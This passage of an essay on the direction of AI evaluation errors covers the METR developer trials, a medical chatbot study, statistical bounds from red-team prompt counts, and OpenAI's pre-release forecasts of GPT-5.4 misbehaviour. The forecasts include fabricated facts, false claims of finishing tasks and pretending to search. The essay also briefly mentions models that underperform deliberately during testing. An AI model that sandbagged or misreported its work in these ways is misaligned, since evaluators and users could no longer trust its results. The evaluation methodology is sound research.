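The curl scans required little of the people who ran them, but in most work the outcome also depends on the user. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial of AI in everyday programming, the source of the 19% slowdown cited in the *International AI Safety Report*.

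Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They first described each task and estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues measured

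change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks done with AI were somewhat harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' advance estimates. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been very small.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed the saving had been 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of 39% and 38%. If METR had relied on the developers' impressions alone, it would have concluded that AI saved time. Much post-release evidence consists of users' impressions, and in this trial those impressions were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

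Becker and colleagues call the slowdown some evidence that AI's abilities in practice may be lower than benchmark scores suggest, but the trial does not show by how much, if at all, earlier tests had overestimated the models. They examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex, with over a million lines of code on average, and much of the relevant knowledge was not written down. The models were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions.

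Only the last of these is mainly a shortcoming of the models. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from their results, which are compatible with large time savings in small new projects or unfamiliar code. Poor elicitation may also have contributed. The developers used few tokens, and better prompts or scaffolds might have made the models more reliable, but the evidence on this was unclear.

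In preliminary tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote code that did the main job but wasn't ready to use in a real project, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* also describes. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works could therefore be accurate but still a poor guide to how much time the model saves.

### When programmers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, this time studying ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). The data are therefore compatible with no effect in either group.

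METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the sample was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. A growing number of developers would not join a study in which they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

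Withholding tasks that AI speeds up can greatly reduce the measured time saving. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 40% of them and doesn't change the rest. The average saving is 20%. If developers withhold half the tasks that AI speeds up, the saving in the remaining sample is 12.5%, and if they withhold all of them, it is zero. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI can't correct this, because it only divides up the tasks that developers submit.

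Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to report how long each task took.

The change from +19% to −18% is not a clean measure of progress because, although the tools were better, only ten of the original 16 developers took part again, and they may have chosen different tasks. METR considers it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The first trial's result may have been correct for the models of early 2025, which are now far out of date.

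This trial probably made AI look worse than it is, because people left out the tasks on which they expected it to do best. That bias grows as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. Public reports of successes have the opposite bias, because people leave out their failures.

### Medical advice from a model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's results with those of people using it on the same problems. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of ten medical situations. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five responses, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a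 search engine or a trusted health website.

| Source of the answer | Contains at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participants' final answers after using a model | under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants without a model as for those with one. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without a model.

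The conversations show that information was lost at two points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely and found that 16 participants began with only part of the relevant information. Seven of the 16 added more later. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

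The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The comparison may exaggerate the loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that listed more conditions were more likely to be counted as correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, fewer than the models suggested to them. They were also paid volunteers imagining an illness, and people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms better or worse.

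Conventional tests would not have predicted the result. Models scored over 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions in several cases where fewer than 20% of the people using them got the answer right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well in different situations from real people.

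### Capability and results in use

The 94.9% and the 34.5% can both be accurate because they measure different things, as do the different scores in the invented example of 100 programs. The 94.9% is too high, by about 60 points, only if it is used to forecast what patients would achieve.

A more knowledgeable model might not help much, as a rough calculation shows. Participants' incomplete descriptions reduced the models' success rate to about 72% of its original level, and participants' choices about what to believe then cut it by about half. If those proportions stayed the same, a model that always identified a relevant condition from the full description would raise the final result only from about 34% to 36%. A model that asked better questions and explained its answers more clearly could raise it much further.

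People can reasonably disagree about whether such a model would be more capable or just easier to use. Doctors interview their patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues argue that medical chatbots need the same skill. Much of the loss counts against the models if their task is to advise the public, but most of it doesn't if they are helping a doctor who already knows what to report. An evaluator who tests whether a model could help a novice make a weapon faces the same choice, since an expert might get far more out of the model than a novice would.

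The setting matters as well as the user. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars as an example. California required companies testing them to report how often the automated system disengaged. These reports don't show which company's system is safest, because the companies tested on different roads and had different reporting practices. Lin and colleagues point out that an AI system with more users, or with users in harder situations, can produce more failures without being less reliable.

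After a release, so many people test a model that they are likely to find embarrassing failures as well as surprising successes. For example, a model that fails once in 1,000 requests produces 1,000 failures over a million requests, while a model that fails once in 100 produces 100 failures over 10,000 requests. Critics would have ten times as many failures to collect from the more reliable model.

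Counting the requests makes it possible to calculate a rate, but that rate still has to be compared with a suitable baseline. One study that Lin and colleagues cite compared the crash rate over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with estimates for human drivers. The comparison is fair only if the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions.

A model can therefore perform poorly because of the user, the task or the setting, even if evaluators estimated its capability correctly. The model may also have changed before release, as when the released o3 scored lower than its preview. A poor result counts against a capability estimate only after someone has ruled out these explanations.

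### Which failures become public

Published failures are a selected sample too. Stenberg's post about the Mythos scan of curl contradicted a famous announcement, and curl is one of the most widely used programs. An equally disappointing scan of an obscure program would have attracted much less attention, if anyone had written about it. Most users never report their failures, but research organisations often do, as METR did when it found no benefit from newer scaffolds.

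Academic papers contain many more negative results, but the models in them are often old. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how old for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, they calculated

gap = score of the best model available at the time of testing − score of the best model the paper tested

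They could calculate the gap for 12,668 of their 18,574 papers. The median was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model in new papers was still GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts gave an evaluation date. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if testing took place on the day of publication, and falls to 3.83 if it took place a year before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. The direction of the gap is much more certain, since about 82% of the papers tested a model below the best available and only 1%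 appeared to test one ahead of it. Wrong dates can produce such apparent leads.

Part of the lag was avoidable. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model whose developer had released a better one in the same family within 90 days of it. Some may have had good reasons for using the weaker model, such as cost. However, about half of all the abstracts presented their conclusions as about AI in general, and their readers would not learn that stronger models existed.

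Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions about AI used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. They planned this comparison before analysing their data, and adjusted for field, year and journal. The negative papers' gaps were 0.29 points smaller, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points smaller to 0.20 points larger.

The test therefore found no clear difference between the models used in negative and positive papers. Negative papers are unlikely to have used much worse models, because even the top of the interval, 0.20 points, is tiny next to the overall median of 10.45. A simpler analysis, without the adjustment for journals, suggested that negative papers had used slightly better models than positive ones. So critics can't dismiss the negative papers on the grounds that they used worse models. But the test covers only published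 papers, so it can't show whether researchers are more likely to abandon a study after disappointing results or good ones.

Negative findings about older models are less reliable than positive ones as evidence about current AI. A newer model can usually do what an older one could, so a positive finding tends to remain true, but a negative finding may stop being true with the next release, even if the research was sound.

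Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not repeat any of the evaluations with better models, so they don't know which conclusions would change. A paper can be correct about GPT-4o, and the best model available at the time might have failed at the same task. For example, in the medical trial, Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, when GPT-4o was a few months old, and published them in February 2026, when it was far behind the best models. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether the people using them would also do better.

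## What can be inferred despite these biases?

Publicity distorts the record of both disappointing results and surprising successes, so neither record shows how often evaluators were wrong. A single result can still refute a claim that is strong enough.

### What one success proves

Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot find the flaw in a certain program when it has a command line and $50 of computation. The claim covers every attempt under those conditions, so one success by a user refutes it, even if that user failed 10,000 times first or a million other users failed without reporting it. Those failures show that success is rare, which still contradicts the developer's claim that it is impossible.

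This is the sense in which Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities, though not upper bounds. A user's success sets a lower bound in the same way. But it refutes the developer's claim only if several conditions hold:

| Condition | What the success shows if the condition fails |
|---|---|
| Someone has verified the success | Nothing yet |
| The user had the model version that the claim was about | Another version can do the task |
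| The claim covered the user's tools | The model can do the task with other tools |
| The user stayed within the stated budget | The model can do the task at a higher cost |
| The user gave no more help than the claim allowed | The user and the model can do the task together |
| The task was one that the claim covered | The model can do a related task |

GPT-6 Astra spent $405 disproving the Erdős conjecture from 1931, which shows that it can disprove the conjecture but not that it can do so for $300. Differences in tools can matter even more than differences in spending. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR on certain agent tasks, in which changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version.

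The condition about the task is the hardest to judge, because evaluators often test a safer substitute for the task they care about. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failing the substitute shows inability at the real task only if the real task requires the same skill, since the model might otherwise reach the goal another way. Success on the substitute shows ability at the real task only if the substitute includes everything that makes the real task hard. For example, a user who gets a model to exploit a flaw in a small practice program has not shown that it can break into a well-defended network.

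Unreported failures also matter if the check on a success is unreliable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the weight of a reproduced success as 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false success from a model that lacks the ability. If ε is 1 in 1,000, a success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1,000. But this assumes that someone checked only one answer. If people check 5,000 wrong answers and publish whatever passes, about five will pass, so a published success is almost no evidence of the ability. With a proof in Lean, ε is close to zero, so this problem hardly arises.

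### What many failures can show

A single failure can't refute the claim that a model sometimes succeeds, since a model that succeeds 70% of the time still fails in 3 attempts out of 10.

Many failures can show that success is rare, provided that someone has counted all the attempts. The 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the success rate p comes from the chance that n independent attempts all fail, (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

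(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported a series of operations without complications. A surgeon with no complications in 100 patients can rule out a rate above 3%, but can't conclude that the operation is free of risk. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 cases. With only 10, the exact limit is 26%, while the rule gives 30%.

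Kaur applies the same calculation to AI safety tests. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the harm rate is probably below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the limit falls to 0.14%. The same arithmetic applies when a model fails every attempt at a difficult task.

Related attempts count for less. Test authors often write many versions of the same prompt, and a model that fails one version is likely to fail the others. If each group contains m prompts and results within a group have correlation ρ, the number of independent attempts is roughly

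n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to 153 independent prompts, which raises the upper limit from about 0.6% to 2%. An expert who sends a model 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has made only one independent attempt in Kaur's sense. A second attempt would require someone to start again without knowing what happened in the first.

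Kaur's example of unclear counting is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts and found that four produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. This gives a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were bad. Users receive individual answers, and readers cannot calculate the rate per answer from the report.

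The upper limit also applies only to the method that the testers used. To judge whether failures indicate a lack of ability, someone has to know how often the method would have worked on a model that had the ability. Kaur calls this rate q₁, and uses q₀ for the rate of apparent successes with a model that lacks it. After n failures,

new odds that the model has the ability = old odds × ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ

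If an automatic checker rules out false successes, the false-success rate q₀ is zero. One failure with a method that works 90% of the time then cuts the odds that the model has the capability to a tenth, but 520 failures with a method that works 1 time in 1,000 don't halve them.

Testers can estimate q₁ by trying their method on a reference model known to have the ability, such as the password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report the result. The estimate will be too high if the model under test is deliberately underperforming and the reference model isn't.

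Once attempts are counted, a success can also be evidence that a model's success rate is low. Suppose a model succeeds either 1% or 0.5% of the time, and testers see one success in 520 attempts. They would expect about five successes at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one. By Kaur's formula, the result favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1. The single success shows that the model can do the task, but the full count suggests that it does so less often than 1% of the time.

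### Bounds on the share of verdicts that were too low

The public record of errors shows little about evaluations in general. In a hypothetical set of 100 pre-release verdicts, later evidence publicly shows that 12 were too low and 3 were too high, and nobody checks the other 85. Underestimates then outnumber overestimates by 4 to 1 in the public record.

The economist Charles Manski worked out what can be concluded when outcomes are missing in this way. His example in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988) comes from a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985 and tried to find them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, the share with a home was 21/106, or 20%. If all 42 did, it was 63/106, or 59%. The true share must lie between these limits, no matter why the men were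 missing.

For the verdicts, the same reasoning gives

12/100 ≤ share too low ≤ (12 + 85)/100

The share that was too low is therefore between 12% and 97%, and the share that was too high is between 3% and 88%. The gap between the limits always equals the unchecked share, which here is 85 percentage points.

A longer record wouldn't narrow the limits by itself. If 1,000 verdicts included 120 shown to be too low, 30 shown to be too high and 850 unchecked, the limits would be the same. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of this branch of statistics, makes the general point that only better data, such as data with fewer missing outcomes, can reduce such problems.

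Manski's bounds require a complete list of the verdicts, like the one the Minneapolis researchers had of the men they interviewed. Nobody seems to have compiled one for AI evaluations. If the total is unknown, the share of verdicts that were too low could be almost anything. The bounds also assume that the 15 checked verdicts are classified correctly, which is doubtful if some of the "underestimates" came from a change in the model or its tools.

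Researchers often narrow the range by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment, and that stronger assumptions generally make conclusions less credible. The public record here contains only errors, because people have little reason to announce that an evaluation was accurate. Assuming that the other 85 verdicts resemble it would lead to the absurd conclusion that all 100 were wrong, 80 of them too low and 20 too high.

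### When the sign reverses

A less drastic assumption is that underestimates and overestimates become public at different rates. If 60% of underestimates become public, the 12 known cases imply 20 in total. If only 10% of overestimates do, the 3 known cases imply 30. The other 50 verdicts were accurate. Most of the errors would then be overestimates, although the public record shows four times as many underestimates.

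In general, let x be the number of verdicts publicly shown to be too low and y the number shown to be too high. If a and b are the shares of each kind that come to light, the estimated totals are x/a and y/b. Overestimates are more common when

y/b > x/a, or equivalently a/b > x/y

The sign therefore reverses when the ratio of reporting rates is greater than the ratio of observed counts. In the example, this happens when underestimates are more than four times as likely to become public as overestimates:

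| Overestimates that come to light | Ratio of reporting rates | Estimated underestimates | Estimated overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 30% | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 15% | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| 5% | 12 | 20 | 60 |

Each row assumes that 60% of underestimates come to light.

This rule is useful because it depends only on the ratio of the two reporting rates. Someone who concludes that evaluations usually err on the low side, because the record shows four underestimates for every overestimate, has to argue only that this ratio is below 4. But that argument needs evidence, and a ratio above 4 is quite plausible. People publicise successes more readily than failures, and showing that a score was too high usually takes many counted attempts.

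For dangerous abilities, the ratio could instead be below 1, because people who misuse a model have reason to keep quiet. The public record would then understate how often evaluations underestimated these abilities, so the same ratio should not be used for both chess problems and computer break-ins.

Chance also matters, because only 15 errors are known. If these are treated as a random sample of the errors that become public, the 95% interval for the share that are underestimates runs from about 52% to 96%. The reporting rate for underestimates could then have to be anywhere from about 1.1 to 22 times the rate for overestimates to reverse the sign.

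### Chance errors in the sign

Even a well-run comparison can point in the wrong direction by chance. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this a Type S (sign) error and defines its rate as the probability that a statistically significant estimate has the wrong sign. It also defines a Type M (magnitude) error, which measures how much significant estimates exaggerate the true effect.

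One study found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was statistically significant, but its standard error was 3.3 percentage points, and other research suggested that any real difference was well below one point. If the real difference was 0.1 percentage points, a significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign 46% of the time and exaggerate the difference 77-fold on average.

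The same can happen when someone retests a model. Suppose a model gets about half of 100 problems right with the original prompt, and a researcher tries a new prompt on another 100. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points. If the new prompt really adds 1 point, a significant result will show a difference of at least 14 points and will have the wrong sign about a third of the time. If it adds 15 points, a significant result will almost never have the wrong sign.

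These calculations assume that the estimates are unbiased, so they correct neither for under-elicitation nor for selective reporting of whole studies.

Statisticians also disagree about how useful the calculations are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they don't help with designing studies or interpreting results, and favours testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size of interest. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, Gelman (2016) says he wouldn't typically use the calculations himself because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance. For evaluations, publishing the estimated difference with its interval is probably more informative than reporting only its sign.

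### Can a test put a capability too high?

Some people might object that we can know the direction of the error without statistics. If capability is the best a model can do, a test result can at most equal it and usually falls short, so every error would be an underestimate.

A model's capability can be defined as the highest success rate of any method allowed under the stated conditions. The tester's method is one of those methods, so its true success rate can't exceed the model's capability. If the model fails honestly, a better method might have helped, but the failure can't make the model look more capable than it is.

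A score can exceed the true success rate of the method that produced it if test questions have leaked, the grader accepts wrong answers, or cheating counts as success.

These effects can outweigh poor elicitation. In the earlier invented example, a developer's test found 40 flaws in 100 programs when the best available method would have found 55. If the model had also recalled the answers for 20 more programs from its training data, the developer would have recorded a score of 60, which is 5 points higher than the best method would score on new programs.

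A tester can also get too high a score without cheating or leaked answers. Suppose ten prompts all have a true success rate of 40%, and a tester tries each on a different set of 100 tasks. By chance, the best of the ten will score about 47.5% on average. Reporting that score as the model's capability is likely to overstate it. Running the winning prompt again on new tasks would correct the error.

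The maximum also depends on whose methods are allowed. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators would have to get close to the "true limit" of an AI system's abilities to judge whether it could cause harm on its own. For misuse by people, evaluators only need to match what those people could achieve. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators versions without safety training and letting them train the model further, while the public gets only monitored access. An evaluator with those advantages could get a genuine result that no member of the public could reach, and that result would overestimate what attackers could do.

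The objection is strongest for verdicts of complete inability, because a score of 0% can't be an overestimate. Anyone who collects mistakes only from statements that a model "cannot" do something will therefore find only underestimates. Such a collection may be accurate and still provide no evidence about evaluations that gave scores between 0% and 100%.

### Size, cost and decisions

The more common kind of error doesn't have to determine the average error. Suppose that 20 of 100 verdicts are 30 points too low, 30 are 10 points too high, and the rest are accurate. The average error is

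(20 × (−30) + 30 × 10) / 100 = −3 points

Most of the errors are overestimates, but the average is slightly too low because the underestimates are larger. Adding 3 points to every score would correct the average but leave each of the 20 underestimates 27 points too low.

A cautious estimate can't simply replace a best estimate either. Suppose model A fails all 100 attempts at a dangerous task, and model B succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The 95% upper limits on their success rates are about 3% for A and 0.05% for B. Someone who treats these limits as the actual success rates will think A is about 60 times as dangerous as B, even though the limits differ mainly because A had fewer tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for caution may mislead people who use them in later calculations, and recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative".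 *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 95% level suggests.

The decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should then require evidence that favours safety by 100 to 1. If the unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the safe one half as often, 915 prompts without a harmful answer are enough. If both rates are 100 times lower, the regulator needs 92,097 such prompts.

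Manski (2026) criticises the common assumption that scientists must accept one hypothesis before anyone can act on their findings. A decision-maker can instead compare options across all the possibilities the evidence leaves open. In the example of 100 verdicts, those possibilities range from 12% too low to 97% too low.

Suppose a developer has to choose whether to add safeguards to a model whose verdict came from this set. To keep the example simple, assume that the model needs safeguards only if its verdict was too low. Needless safeguards cost 1 unit, and leaving out necessary ones costs either 10 units or 3. The table shows the expected costs:

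| Share of verdicts that were too low | With safeguards | Without safeguards, if a missed danger costs 10 | Without safeguards, if a missed danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 97% | 0.03 | 9.70 | 2.91 |

If the loss from a missed danger is 10, adding safeguards gives the lower expected loss over the whole range, even at 20%, the case in which overestimates outnumbered underestimates by 30 to 20. The developer should therefore add them without waiting to find out whether evaluations usually underestimate capability.

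If a missed danger carries a loss of 3, the best choice depends on the unknown share. A developer who is confident that the share is 20% should leave the safeguards out, because the expected loss is 0.60 without them and 0.80 with them. A developer with no basis for choosing any figure in the range could use minimax regret, a rule that Manski favours. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen option and the loss from the best option in the same circumstances. The greatest possible regret is 0.52 (0.88 − 0.36) with safeguards and 2.88 (2.91 − 0.03) without them. The rule selects the option with the smaller maximum regret, so this developer would add the safeguards.

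## Which studies could measure the direction of error?

Better data could narrow the range of 12% to 97% that left the developer unsure. To show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common, researchers have to commit to their predictions before anyone knows the outcomes, look equally hard for both kinds of error, and publish both. In June 2026, OpenAI published a study that meets most of these requirements, though it forecast unwanted behaviour rather than capability.

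### Forecasting misbehaviour before a release

Williams and colleagues wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
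4. Count each kind with automated graders, and freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

The main test was on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to false claims of having finished a task, and checked the forecasts against about 700,000 real conversations. They also worked out what the method would have predicted for earlier GPT-5 models.

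They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not predict any change. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, the one release with frozen forecasts. The simulation got all four right and the challenging prompts got two.

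A simpler rival was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better. If K of N real replies misbehave in some way and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's score is

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss means that the outcome was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The data therefore did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66), but they don't show that the simulation was worse either. Common behaviours have the most weight in the loss, and without one of them, fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the lower average.

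The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It came closer than the simple assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it works best.

### How often the forecasts were too low

Because Williams and colleagues list every forecast for GPT-5.4, including the accurate ones, it is possible to count the errors in each direction. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, seven were too high, and one matched the real rate. The table gives some examples, as rates per 100,000 replies:

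| Behaviour | Forecast | Real rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times too low |
| False statements about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | almost none |
| Hiding uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 times too high |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 times too high |

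A split of 12 to 7 is weak evidence of a bias. If both directions were equally likely and the errors were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 36% of the time. The large errors are more one-sided, since all nine forecasts that missed by more than a factor of 1.5 were too low. The retrospective forecasts of forbidden content for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were also too low more often than too high, by 12 to 6. The simulation therefore probably tends to underestimate misbehaviour, but all the forecasts came from similar software, so one flaw could have caused many of the errors.

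### Separating the simulation from changed usage

A forecast can fail because the simulation is unrealistic or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations that people had later had with GPT-5.4 itself. With GPT-5.4 writing the replies in both replays,

forecast / real rate = (rate in old conversations / rate in new conversations) × (rate in new conversations / real rate)

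The two replays use the same model and simulator, so the ratio between them measures the effect of changed usage. The ratio of the replay of new conversations to the real rate measures the effect of the simulator, because both come from the same model and conversations. Suppose the real rate is 30, the replay of new conversations gives 10, and the replay of old ones gives 15. The forecast of 15 is half the real rate, because the simulator cut the rate to a third and using old conversations raised it by half.

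For GPT-5.4, the simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since corrected this. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search may return different results a month later.

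The frozen forecasts replaced earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had estimated at the model's release that 99.9534% of replies would not violate the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. After the release, the researchers improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real outcomes. The new forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but not entirely before release. For harassment, the new forecast of 36.5 violations per 100,000 was further from the real rate of 63.4 than the earlier forecast of about 47.

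Registration also made later corrections visible. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found an error in their calculations for the challenging prompts and a wrongly copied number that had favoured the simulation. Correcting the calculation error weakened the evidence that the simulation beat the challenging prompts, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047. They published the results before and after the corrections, and say that the corrected test no longer counts as confirmation.

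OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the models, but warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also measures only what a model does in ordinary use, not what it could do for a determined expert.

### A matching study of capability

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card gives numerical forecasts for misbehaviour, but it describes its capability test results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or other scaffolds might reveal more capability. A later success can't contradict a lower bound. A study of the direction of capability errors would need assessments that could prove either too high or too low.

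The card does contain one such verdict: OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.4 had no plausible chance of reaching its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. To make this checkable, OpenAI would have to register the tasks, model snapshot, tools, budget and user skill that the verdict assumed, along with the result that would prove it wrong. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, similarly gives full credit only if a developer states what evidence would have overturned its conclusion and whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Kaur would add the lowest success rate the test could detect, how the evaluators chose their prompts, and the rule for turning the results into a decision.

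Evaluators should also commit to their methods before they can adjust them to get a particular result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering an experiment and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on questions with known answers, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none). Of the seven set-ups that had produced a false finding on an existing model, six did not produce one on the next model.

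Preregistration protects against false findings, but if a prompt that works on one model often fails on the next, an evaluator who registers an exact prompt months ahead may under-elicit the new model. It would be better to register the amount of elicitation effort and the rule for choosing the best method, and leave the prompt open.

An independent organisation would then keep the full list of verdicts and recheck a random sample a year later. Random selection matters because people usually retest a model when they already suspect an error. Most results are never measured a second time. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results for 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. In 52% of the 181 cases where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5%. These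 cases were not a random sample, so the 52% figure can't be applied to other evaluations.

### Old and new tools, old and new models

The recheck should test the original snapshot and a current model with the same sets of tools. Suppose someone also tests a newer model in the invented example of 100 programs, and finds these numbers of flaws:

| Tools | Original snapshot | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
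| The developer's original scaffold | 40 | 50 |
| The best tools available on the test date | 55 | 70 |
| The best tools available now | 80 | 95 |

The gap between the original 40 and today's 95 is 55 points. Under-elicitation accounts for 15 of them, later tools for 25 and the newer model for 15. The last two figures depend on the order of the comparison, because the newer model gains only 10 points with the original scaffold. Only the 15 points from under-elicitation count as a testing error.

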